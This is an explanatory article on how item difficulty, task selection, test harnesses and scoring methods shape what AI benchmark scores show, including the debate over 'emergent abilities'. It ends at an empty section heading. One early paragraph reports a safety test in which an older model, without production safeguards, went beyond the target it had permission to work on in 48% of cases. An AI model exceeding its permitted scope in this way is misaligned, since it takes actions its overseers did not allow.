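# How the difficulty and choice of tasks shape what AI benchmarks show

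## What does a benchmark's score depend on besides the model?

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks, with a fixed way of marking the answers, that people use to measure and compare AI models. Each task or question is an item. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, uses a benchmark called FrontierCode 2.0 with 132 items, each a programming job in a real open-source project. A model passes an item if its code change is good enough for the project's maintainers to accept. A benchmark's score summarizes the results in one number, most often the percentage of items the model solves.

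Those 132 jobs matter mainly for what they represent. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, defines a benchmark as a set of items that represent some wider task or ability, typically chosen by a community of researchers as a shared basis for comparison. The word comes from surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that held a levelling rod so that surveyors could measure heights from a known point. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the traditional method in machine learning is to split the data in two, let builders do whatever they like with the training part, and rank their models on the test part.

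Benchmark rankings can affect funding and interest across a whole field, as two cases in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) show. In 1987, a speech-to-text benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the best AI of the day did no better than plain statistical methods, which helped to dry up funding for years. Interest returned in 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark of sorting pictures into classes. People also compare scores across years to track progress, and they use benchmarks to help decide whether a model is safe to release. The European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk".

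Safety scores also depend on the choice of test items. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A result of 0% could mean that the model behaves well or that the items offer too little temptation, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

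### Easy items and hard items

Two imaginary models, Model A and Model B, each solve every item up to a certain difficulty, which is somewhat higher for Model B. Here are their results on three tests of ten items each.

| Test | Items both solve | Items only B solves | Items neither solves | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly easy | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Mostly hard | 2 | 6 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
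| Nearly all very hard | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0% | 10% |

The models are the same in every row. On the easy test they look nearly tied, on the hard one B looks four times as good, and on the very hard one both look very weak. The gap between the two scores is the share of items that are too hard for A but not for B. Real models sometimes miss an easy item and solve a hard one, but the gap still depends on how hard the items are.

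GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an average over several benchmarks (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). But on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same test conditions. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the puzzle games also require different skills from the office work, coding and science in the index.

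Artificial Analysis released the fifth version of the index in October 2026, with several harder or revised benchmarks. Many current models have an effort setting, which controls how much computation they use before answering. Moving GPT-6.1 Sol from low to maximum effort raised its score by 10 points on the previous version and by 20 on the new one. Because both comparisons use the same model, the doubling must come from the changes to the tests and their weights in the average.

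The same update widened the gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download and run, or soon will be able to) from 3 points to 12. This change is harder to interpret because it fits two explanations. Harder items could have spread the models out, as in the table. Or the new version could give more weight to subjects in which open models are weaker. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) raises the possibility that developers of open models put limited resources into a few central areas, such as coding, and neglect the rest.

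The frontier is the group of most capable models at a given date. In November 2026, the leaders were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, by the measure used in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). A benchmark's floor is the range of ability in which every model gets nearly the lowest possible score, which is zero, or the score expected from guessing if the items are multiple choice. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, most open-weights models are on or near the floor, scoring under 10%, while the leader reaches 63%. A buyer can therefore use the scores to compare strong models but can learn very little from them about weak ones.

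A benchmark is at its ceiling when every model gets nearly the highest score. GPT-6 Astra reached 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Even a far better model could gain at most two points on that FrontierMath tier and none on ExploitBench.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, usually near the top of the scale, that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically alike and approach the highest that anyone has observed. It found 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks in or close to this state. If the top models cluster well below any plausible ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation instead, because a new kind of model might still pull ahead.

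How much a score varies by chance depends on the number of tasks. If a model's true success rate on tasks of some kind is $s$, its score on $n$ such tasks has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. For a model near 60% on the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. The three best models there scored 63%, 59% and 58%. Comparing them on identical tasks removes some of the noise, but another 70 tasks of the same kind could easily put the three in a different order.

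### The software around the model

A benchmark score depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model each task, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember from one step to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The second run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

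Reasoning effort affected the score much less than the harness did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its result at maximum effort in the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already attributed the low official scores of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a harness that lacked those two features.

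Both figures for GPT-6 Astra are valid. A common harness tests every model under the same conditions, which a ranking requires. A harness fitted to the model gives a closer estimate of what a customer can get out of it, which matters to someone worried about dangerous abilities. Comparing a score from one kind of harness with a score from the other can mislead readers.

On other tests, more effort raises scores considerably. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. A reported score is therefore incomplete without the settings used and the cost.

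### Where selection enters

A benchmark's items and its published scores both depend on human choices. People decide which kinds of task are worth testing, which candidate items to keep, and which results to publish.

Benchmark makers usually leave their choice among kinds of task unstated, but Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) state theirs openly in *GDPx*. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors, so their benchmark covers chip design, quantitative trading, law, cybersecurity and seven other fields, and intentionally leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12% on it. This score shouldn't be read as a measure of performance on work in general, because they picked the eleven fields for their value to AI companies and their customers.

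The choice of tasks can decide which model ranks first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also computes versions for single subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. If the field tested more programming than mathematics, a different model would have ranked first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warned that this bias also has a slower effect, because popular tasks favour certain types of model and hold back the development of others.

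Benchmarks also often keep to tasks that are easy to grade, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They instead gave models real jobs from their own office, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The two leading models averaged 65%. When Hong repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two then at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Both the index scores and the office results can be correct, because they measure performance on different tasks.

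A benchmark's score depends on which questions its makers choose within a subject. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, but Artificial Analysis scores models on only 40 of them. It dropped the 30 that each of seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra gets 72% on the remaining questions and Claude Opus 5.5 gets 61%. If both would still solve all 30 dropped questions, they would score 84% and about 78% on the full set, so the cut lowers both scores and widens the gap between them from 6 points to 11. Dropping them makes sense because questions that every strong model answers correctly can't help rank strong models. But the 72% comes from questions chosen because they gave such models trouble, so treating it as GPT-6 Astra's success rate in physics would underestimate the model.

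Finally, benchmark comparisons depend on which scores companies publish and how people compare them. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and a widely shared comparison set this against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the mismatched pair without a caveat. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large, so the comparison exaggerated a real advance. Missing results are harder to notice than mismatched ones. The programmer Simon Willison remarked at the time that Anthropic's rival model, Claude Fable 5, had no published score on the benchmark.

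Companies have reasons to be selective about the results they publish. Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmark scores as part of corporate marketing, useful for attracting customers and investors, and note that developers can easily cherry-pick results when outsiders don't have the details of the test. They cite a review of 24 language-model benchmarks, only four of which came with scripts for repeating the results. Researchers who study benchmarks face the same problem. Akhtar and colleagues warn that the public leaderboards they relied on may be incomplete or selectively reported.

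All this is harder to correct for because models improve quickly. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. On that index, GPT-4 stood at 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and had a score of 99.9% by early September. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

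A benchmark that stays useful for only half a year records a small part of models' progress. Its makers might record more by including items of every difficulty, from trivial to far beyond any current model. Can they spread the difficulty evenly enough that gradual progress produces a gradual rise in score? Most benchmarks don't try, and are released only when models are already close to having the capability being tested. Why are they released so late? And how do money and incentives affect what gets measured, given that someone has to pay for the items and AI companies have the most to gain from the scores?

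## When does steady progress look sudden on a benchmark?

On paper, an even spread of difficulty does turn steady progress into a steady rise in score. To show this, we need a rule for how a model's chance of solving an item depends on the model and the item. The usual rule comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that researchers first used to analyse exams taken by people. It gives each AI model a single number, its ability $\theta$, and gives each item a difficulty $b$ on the same scale. The chance of success is then

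$$P(\text{solve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The slope $a$ sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. With $a = 3$, a model one unit below the item's difficulty solves it about 5% of the time, and a model one unit above solves it about 95%. For multiple-choice items, the curve starts from the guessing rate, which is 25% with four options.

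A benchmark's score is the average of these chances over its items. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat it as an average over the difficulty distribution, meaning the way the items are spread from easy to hard. For $n$ items with difficulties $b_1, \dots, b_n$, the expected score is

$$S(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_i)}}$$

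The table applies this formula with $a = 3$ to a series of models whose ability rises by two units from one model to the next. The bell-shaped spread is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Difficulty of the items | Ability −4 | Ability −2 | Ability 0 | Ability 2 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0% | 0.2% | 50% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Evenly from −4 to 4 | 3% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 97% |
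| Bell-shaped around 0 | 1% | 11% | 50% | 89% | 99% |
| Half at −3, half at 3 | 2% | 48% | 50% | 52% | 98% |

The models improve at the same pace in every row. A small gain in ability raises the score only on items near the model's current level, because the model already solves much easier items and still fails much harder ones. So how steeply the score rises depends on how many items are near that level. In the second row, each unit of difficulty contains an eighth of the items, so the score rises by about 12.5 points per unit of ability, and a little less at the ends, where the items run out. In the first row, all the items become solvable at the same level of ability, so the score rises by up to 75 points per unit, six times as fast.

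With a bell-shaped spread of task difficulty, scores rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly at the end. Someone who saw only the first three scores in that row (1%, 11%, 50%) would probably conclude that progress was accelerating, while someone who saw only the last three (50%, 89%, 99%) would conclude that it was stalling.

In the last row, the score hardly moves while ability rises by four units, because the benchmark has a coverage gap, a range of difficulty with no items. Running the test more often doesn't solve this. Sun and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no number of repeated runs will reveal an improvement smaller than the widest gap.

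A benchmark can also produce a gradual curve because its items have a low slope, meaning they separate strong models from weak ones poorly. If all the items have difficulty 0 but the slope is only 0.5, the five scores are 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. A gradual curve therefore doesn't prove that the items are evenly spread in difficulty.

The same arithmetic can make it look as if AI has begun to catch up on hard tasks. Suppose a benchmark has easy items at difficulty −2 and hard ones at 2. As ability rises from −4 to 0, the success rate goes from almost nothing to almost 100% on the easy items and barely changes on the hard ones. As ability rises from 0 to 4, all the gains are on the hard items. *CurveShift* (2026) reports this pattern in data from METR, a group that tests AI models on tasks measured by how long they take humans. Over the years, the fastest gains moved to harder tasks. Steady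 growth in one ability can produce this shift, so the shift alone doesn't show that models have started to improve in a new way.

### Tasks with many steps

All-or-nothing scoring of long tasks also causes jumps. Suppose a task takes ten steps, one mistake ruins the result, and a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability $p^{10}$. Raising $p$ from 50% to 90% raises the completion rate from 0.1% to 35%, and raising it from 90% to 100% adds the remaining 65 points. The effect is stronger with 100 steps, where a model that gets 95% of steps right finishes 0.6% of the tasks and one that gets 99% right finishes 37%.

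In the logistic model, however, extra steps mostly make a task harder and only slightly steepen its curve. If each step follows the logistic curve, a ten-step task reaches a 50% completion rate when the AI model gets 93% of steps right. At that point, its curve is about a third steeper than a single step's curve at its own halfway point. The ability needed to reach 50% grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. A benchmark that mixes short and long tasks therefore covers a wider range of difficulty and can still show a gradual rise, while tasks of about equal length bunch together in difficulty.

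### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

From 2022 on, researchers argued over whether sudden jumps in scores were real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They plotted scores against the computation used in training and found dozens of tasks on which models scored near chance until they passed some size, then did much better. GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until its training reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and Google's LaMDA needed about $10^{23}$.

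Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a larger model without the changes they had proposed, later scored above chance. Extrapolating from GPT-3's flat scores would have wrongly predicted that larger models would also do no better than guessing. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, tests on smaller models may not predict them.

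BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, came with two measures of how scores change with model size. Linearity is high if the score rises steadily, and breakthroughness is high if most of the gain comes in a rare large step. Breakthroughness is the total gain divided by the median step from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, so breakthroughness is 8.5. Four evenly spaced scores over the same range would give 3.

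The BIG-bench researchers noticed that some jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit. Wei and colleagues also warned that counting only exact matches as correct could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-bench tasks, larger models assigned higher probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed near zero. Wei and colleagues considered the scoring method only a partial explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the answer has only one part.

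In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a general argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way answers are scored can make steady progress look sudden. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Suppose the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size. The chance of getting a whole five-token answer right is then roughly the fifth power of that chance, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs. They tested this on arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family. When only exact matches counted, ability on longer answers seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement looked smooth. With many more test questions, they found that even the small models scored slightly above chance under exact matching.

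Gaps between model sizes also contributed to the appearance of sudden progress. The four available GPT-3 models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest is about 26 times the size of the next largest, and with no models in between, smooth improvement can easily look like a jump.

They also examined the jumps that others had reported on BIG-bench. More than 92% appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the tasks use those methods. A more direct test is to change the scoring and keep everything else fixed. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's stated probabilities, the jumps disappeared. They also created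 artificial jumps in image models by counting a set of pictures as correct only if the model classified every picture correctly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes only that some reported emergent abilities seem to be mirages, and explicitly does not rule out real ones. Berti and colleagues think the paper still overstates the case. For instance, counting wrong tokens is an odd way to judge arithmetic, because if the right sum is 9724, the answer 2724 can count as a single error although it is off by 7,000. Berti and colleagues also list tasks on which scores jump even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

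Later experiments found sudden changes that scoring alone can't explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed models of three sizes through training and tracked their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve test sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores rose gradually rather than jumping. On the two exam benchmarks, the turning point remained when the researchers scored models by the probability they gave to the correct option. Du and colleagues suspect that these tests are simply harder. If so, the result resembles what happens on a benchmark whose items are all well above the early models' ability.

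Chance in training can also make progress look sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random starting point and finds that their results split into failures and successes, even with a continuous score. Berti and colleagues describe one set of these experiments, in which the researchers trained 200 to 250 small models at each size. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. A series with only one model per size can therefore show a jump that depends partly on luck, and developers of the largest models rarely train more than one.

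A model can learn individual skills abruptly even when its total score rises smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) discusses a theory that a model learns many separate skills, each quite suddenly, and that the sum of these jumps looks like a smooth curve. Similarly, in the second row of the table above, each item has a steep curve and the average is almost straight. Broad surveys of models fit this account. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) checked twelve benchmarks across thousands of open models and found no sharp transition on any of them, although the largest models did slightly worse on some.

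Even a metric that changes smoothly can be hard to predict from scale. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five families of models on multiple-choice questions. On one science benchmark, the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it might write, tracked training computation closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When they compared only the listed options, the correlation was that strong for about 40% of questions, because the result also depends on the probability assigned to the wrong options, which fluctuates from model to model. Switching to the Brier score, a smooth metric, did not restore the strong correlation.

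Many of the jumps reported in 2022 came from the scoring method, small tests or widely spaced models. Some abrupt changes in learning are real, but we can't distinguish the two kinds of jump from a score curve alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a different scoring method, a different subset of items and a different prompt, and whether anything inside the model changed at the same time.

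### Can the slope of a score curve show the speed of progress?

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob (2026) extends the worry about sudden jumps to every slope and bend in a graph of benchmark scores. A typical benchmark combines varied tasks, and whoever picks them decides how many points each stretch of progress adds, usually without a principled reason. A ten-point gain early on may therefore reflect more or less real progress than a ten-point gain later. Vaintrob accepts such scores for rough rankings and for recording milestones, but they don't support claims that progress is slowing, that AI is halfway to some goal, or that models will reach 80% by the end of the year.

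Vaintrob's main example is FrontierMath, which the essay describes as a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A new model that scores 20 points higher has solved 60 more problems. A new training method may have made it much better at mathematics, or the 60 problems may have been similar and all required one skill that earlier models lacked. Someone has to look at the problems to find out. The order of difficulty isn't fixed either, since some models solved fewer of the easier problems than their rivals but more of the hardest ones. This is a problem for the logistic model above, which assumes that a single number describes each AI model.

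Vaintrob calls the essay rough and claims no background in statistics, but the table above supports its central point. When ability rises from −2 to 0, the score rises by 50, 25, 39 or 2 points, depending only on where the items lie on the difficulty scale.

If we know the difficulties, however, we can partly undo the distortion. On the benchmark with every item at difficulty 0, the formula $\theta = \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ converts a score $s$ back into an ability, so scores of about 0.2%, 50% and 99.8% become −2, 0 and 2 again. This requires good estimates of difficulty, which researchers must fit from the results of many models. The method also fails when scores reach 0% or 100%. On a test of 100 such items, the models with abilities −4 and −2 would both usually score zero, so we could not tell them apart from their scores.

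Even after a perfect correction, equal steps on the ability scale may not be equal steps in usefulness, or in whatever else we mean by AI progress. In the example, one unit of ability multiplies the odds of solving an item by about 20. Replacing the logistic function with another S-shaped curve would also change the spacing between the models somewhat. Scales that combine many benchmarks have the same problem.

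Comparing the dates when models reached a given score avoids the problem of units, because stretching the vertical axis changes how large a gain looks but not when it happened. If the best open-weights model reaches 40% nine months after the best closed model did, the lag is nine months on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. We can also ask whether that lag is growing. A gap measured in points, such as the one that grew from 3 to 12 when Artificial Analysis revised its index, can change with the scale. The lag in months still depends on which tasks are in the benchmark.

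A trend that has been straight so far might still predict well for a while, even on a distorted axis. In the bell-shaped row of the table, the scores 11%, 50% and 89% lie on a straight line, with 39 points between neighbours. Extending the line gives 128% for the next model, which scores 99%. The gain shrank because the benchmark ran out of hard items, not because the models' progress slowed. A straight line is safer to extend if we know that plenty of items remain above the current level.

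Another reader argued that the percentage of correct answers on a respected exam is a fairly natural measure, since we use it to judge people. But people's exam results are useful mainly because they correlate with practical skill, and the essay quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI warning that we can't assume the same correlation in AI systems.

Bends that appear on many benchmarks at once are better evidence of a real change in the speed of progress, because the benchmarks' items are less likely to bunch at the same level of difficulty by chance. Vaintrob also doubts this evidence, because benchmark makers tend to look for tasks that separate current models. Their choices are therefore related, and 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth only about three independent observations.

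Vaintrob is less worried about three kinds of measure. The first is a direct estimate of a real quantity, such as an AI agent's profit, how much faster people work with AI help, or METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. These quantities have units that exist outside the test. People still have to judge whether going from one hour to two is as much progress as going from ten hours to eleven, or from ten to twenty.

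Scores with units defined by the activity itself are also acceptable. Elo ratings, for example, predict how often one chess player beats another. The gap between two ratings corresponds to exact winning chances, but it doesn't measure how much better the stronger player's moves are.

The last exception is a set of tasks sampled with unusual care. Vaintrob's example is GDPval, which tries to sample knowledge work representatively and has judges compare AI output with human work without knowing which is which. With a representative sample, the score measures how often AI output wins on this kind of work. If most knowledge work is similarly difficult, the sampled tasks will be too, and steady progress will still produce a sudden rise in the score. That rise is informative because it means a large share of real work has come within reach at about the same time.

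## How is difficulty measured, and how evenly do existing benchmarks cover it?

Benchmark makers need to know how hard each item is to spread items evenly across difficulty levels. They can ask experts, see how many people succeed, infer difficulty from many AI models' answers, or rate the skills and knowledge each item requires. These methods often give different results, and a method based on models' answers can't rank items that no model solves.

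### Difficulty for people

Many benchmarks rely on experts to label difficulty. Epoch AI's FrontierMath has four tiers, which run from advanced undergraduate mathematics to research problems. MATH, a set of competition problems, has five levels. The organisers of contests such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) usually put the hardest problems last. Such labels rank problems by difficulty but don't measure how much harder one is than another. For example, they don't show whether the step from FrontierMath's third tier to its fourth is as large as the step from its first to its second. Problems in the same tier also count as equally hard.

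Exam boards try questions out on people and measure difficulty by the share who answer incorrectly. For example, more than 300 medical students answered each of 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam. This method measures difficulty more finely than sorting questions into a few tiers, but every new question needs a new trial, and few people could attempt research mathematics. METR instead records how long people take to complete a task.

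### Fitting difficulty to the answers of AI models

Sun and colleagues used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of items from 25 popular benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, logic, medicine, instruction following and AI agent tasks.

1. They chose models of very different strength. For the 21 benchmarks without agents, they used 12 open-weights models with between 1.7 and 397 billion parameters. They divided a public leaderboard into ten bands by score, picked one model at random from each band, and added one from the top and one from the bottom. For the four agent benchmarks, they reused published results, including those of several leading proprietary models.
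2. They ran each of the 12 models on every item between 4 and 32 times and recorded how often it succeeded. The agent results had one run per item.
3. They looked for the abilities and difficulties that best explain these success rates. Their formula is the logistic one from the previous section, with the slope fixed at 1 and a guessing rate for multiple-choice items.
4. They checked that the estimates were stable. When they left out one of the 12 models and fitted again, the new difficulties had an average correlation of 0.99 with the old ones, and never less than 0.91.

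To illustrate the third step, suppose three models have abilities −2, 0 and 2. They would solve an item of difficulty 0 in 12%, 50% and 88% of attempts, or 50% on average. For an item of difficulty 2, the rates would be 2%, 12% and 50%, or 21% on average. So if we observe an average of 21%, we can place the item's difficulty near 2. In practice nobody knows the abilities beforehand, so the software estimates abilities and difficulties together.

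Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the predictions. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed zero. Sun and colleagues set it by assuming in advance that abilities and difficulties each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This assumption also pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

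They prefer this method to a simple failure rate because difficulty should depend on which models fail an item as well as on how many. But if every model tries every item equally often and the formula has no guessing rate, an item's difficulty depends only on its total number of correct answers. An item that only weak models solve gets the same difficulty as one that only strong models solve, if their totals match. The method then ranks items in the same order as failure rate does, and adds only an estimate of how far apart the items are in difficulty.

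Giving each item its own slope would use the missing information. Sun and colleagues tried this, but the simpler version scored better on 21 of the 25 benchmarks under a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. They also tried giving each model two or three abilities, but most of those fits didn't reach stable values. Twelve models are probably too few to estimate several abilities, so this failure is only weak evidence that one ability per model is enough.

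### Items that no model solves

Suppose the three models in the example each try an item eight times and always fail. If the item's difficulty were 4, the chance of 24 failures would be 31%. At difficulty 6 it would be 85%, and at difficulty 10 it would be 99.7%. A higher difficulty always fits the answers better, so we can estimate a rough lower limit on the item's difficulty from them, but no upper limit.

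An assumption like the one above produces a finite estimate, but it gives every unsolved item the same estimate, because the models' results on all of them are identical. A problem just beyond the best model's ability would be rated as difficult as one that models won't solve for another ten years. More attempts help only if some model occasionally succeeds. Items that every model always solves can't be ranked either, for the same reason.

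A difficulty scale that includes items no current model can solve therefore has to rank those items by people's success rates, working times or judgement. Such a scale is useful for tracking AI progress only if models later solve the items in roughly the same order.

### Do people and AI models find the same items hard?

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 21 models, up to GPT-5, to estimate how hard each question on four exams was for models, and compared this with how hard it was for students. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.39 for the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admission test. It was about 0.3 for both the SAT's reading and writing part and a Cambridge test of English reading, and 0.13 for a medical licensing exam.

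These correlations are low partly because the exams were too easy for the models. For 76% of the medical questions, at least 90% of the models answered correctly, which leaves few questions to rank. Even so, the difficulty of a medical question for students was almost useless for predicting whether models would get it wrong. Of the third that students found hardest, 70% were easy for nearly all the models, close to the share for the whole exam. Difficulty for students was somewhat predictive on SAT mathematics, where 32% of the hardest third were easy for nearly all the models, compared with 55% of all the questions.

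On every exam, most models failed 1.3% or fewer of the questions that students found easiest. This may not hold outside exams, because models have trained on a lot of text that resembles exam questions.

Asking an AI model how hard students would find a question isn't a reliable way to measure difficulty. The estimates that Li and colleagues collected had an average correlation of 0.28 with students' results. GPT-5 reached 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 reached 0.44, so models that were better at solving problems weren't reliably better at estimating difficulty. The stronger models' estimates matched one another more closely than they matched the students' results.

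FrontierMath shows a different kind of disagreement. Vaintrob noted that some models did worse than their rivals on the easier problems but better on the hardest. Either those models had different mathematical strengths, or the experts' difficulty tiers don't match what is difficult for AI.

Which items are hard also depends on the AI model. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six models by overall performance on a benchmark and had each answer every item 20 times. They flagged an item if the success rate fell from weaker to stronger models by more than chance would explain. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they flagged 48% to 58% of items, depending on the models used. On MATH they flagged 4% to 8%. Their test allows up to 5% of normal items to be flagged by mistake, so many of the flags on MATH could be due to chance.

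The choice of models mattered most on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Hu and colleagues flagged 4% of its items using six models from the Qwen2.5 family and 28% using a mixture of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek-derived models. An item's place in the order therefore depends partly on which models tried it.

Fitted difficulties are more trustworthy for contest mathematics than for graduate science questions, because a single difficulty scale fits the mathematics results better. In Sun and colleagues' data, the weaker of two models did better than the stronger in only 4% to 6% of item-by-item comparisons on three recent years of the AIME, compared with 25% on GPQA.

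### Rating what a task demands

Another approach is to read each item and rate what it requires, and in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for doing this. Eleven cover mental skills such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the task is and how long it is. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (not needed) to "5 or above" and gives three example items per level. For example, a puzzle about what a person with a false belief will do might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

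Length has its own rubric because putting ten simple additions into one item makes the item harder without requiring more mathematics. The extra additions raise the length rating, which increases with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, but they don't change the quantitative rating.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. Models did much worse at estimating how difficult students find questions. GPT-4o probably did better here because the rubrics and examples define what each level means.

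One way to measure an AI model's ability on a rubric is to select the items that no other rubric rates higher, plot the model's success rate at each level of difficulty, and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science knowledge was 4.3, and it scored 62% on the selected items. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower the score to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. This measure also doesn't depend on other models' answers, whereas difficulties fitted to models' answers can shift whenever a new group of models is added.

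The ratings also help predict success on new items. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on them and tested how often it gave a solved item a higher chance of success than an unsolved one. It did so 84% of the time on items from familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks, compared with 50% for guessing.

People can rate an item that no model has solved, but these scales don't yet extend far beyond what the best models can do. The top level combines everything from 5 upwards, and the collection has so few very hard items that the best models still succeed fairly often at level 5. Estimates of ability above 5 are therefore extrapolations that depend heavily on an artificial data point, which sets success to zero at level 20 and carries half the weight in the fit. Higher levels would be easy to describe, but nobody can check whether level 7 is harder for AI than level 6 until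 some model begins to solve such items.

### How evenly are 25 benchmarks spread?

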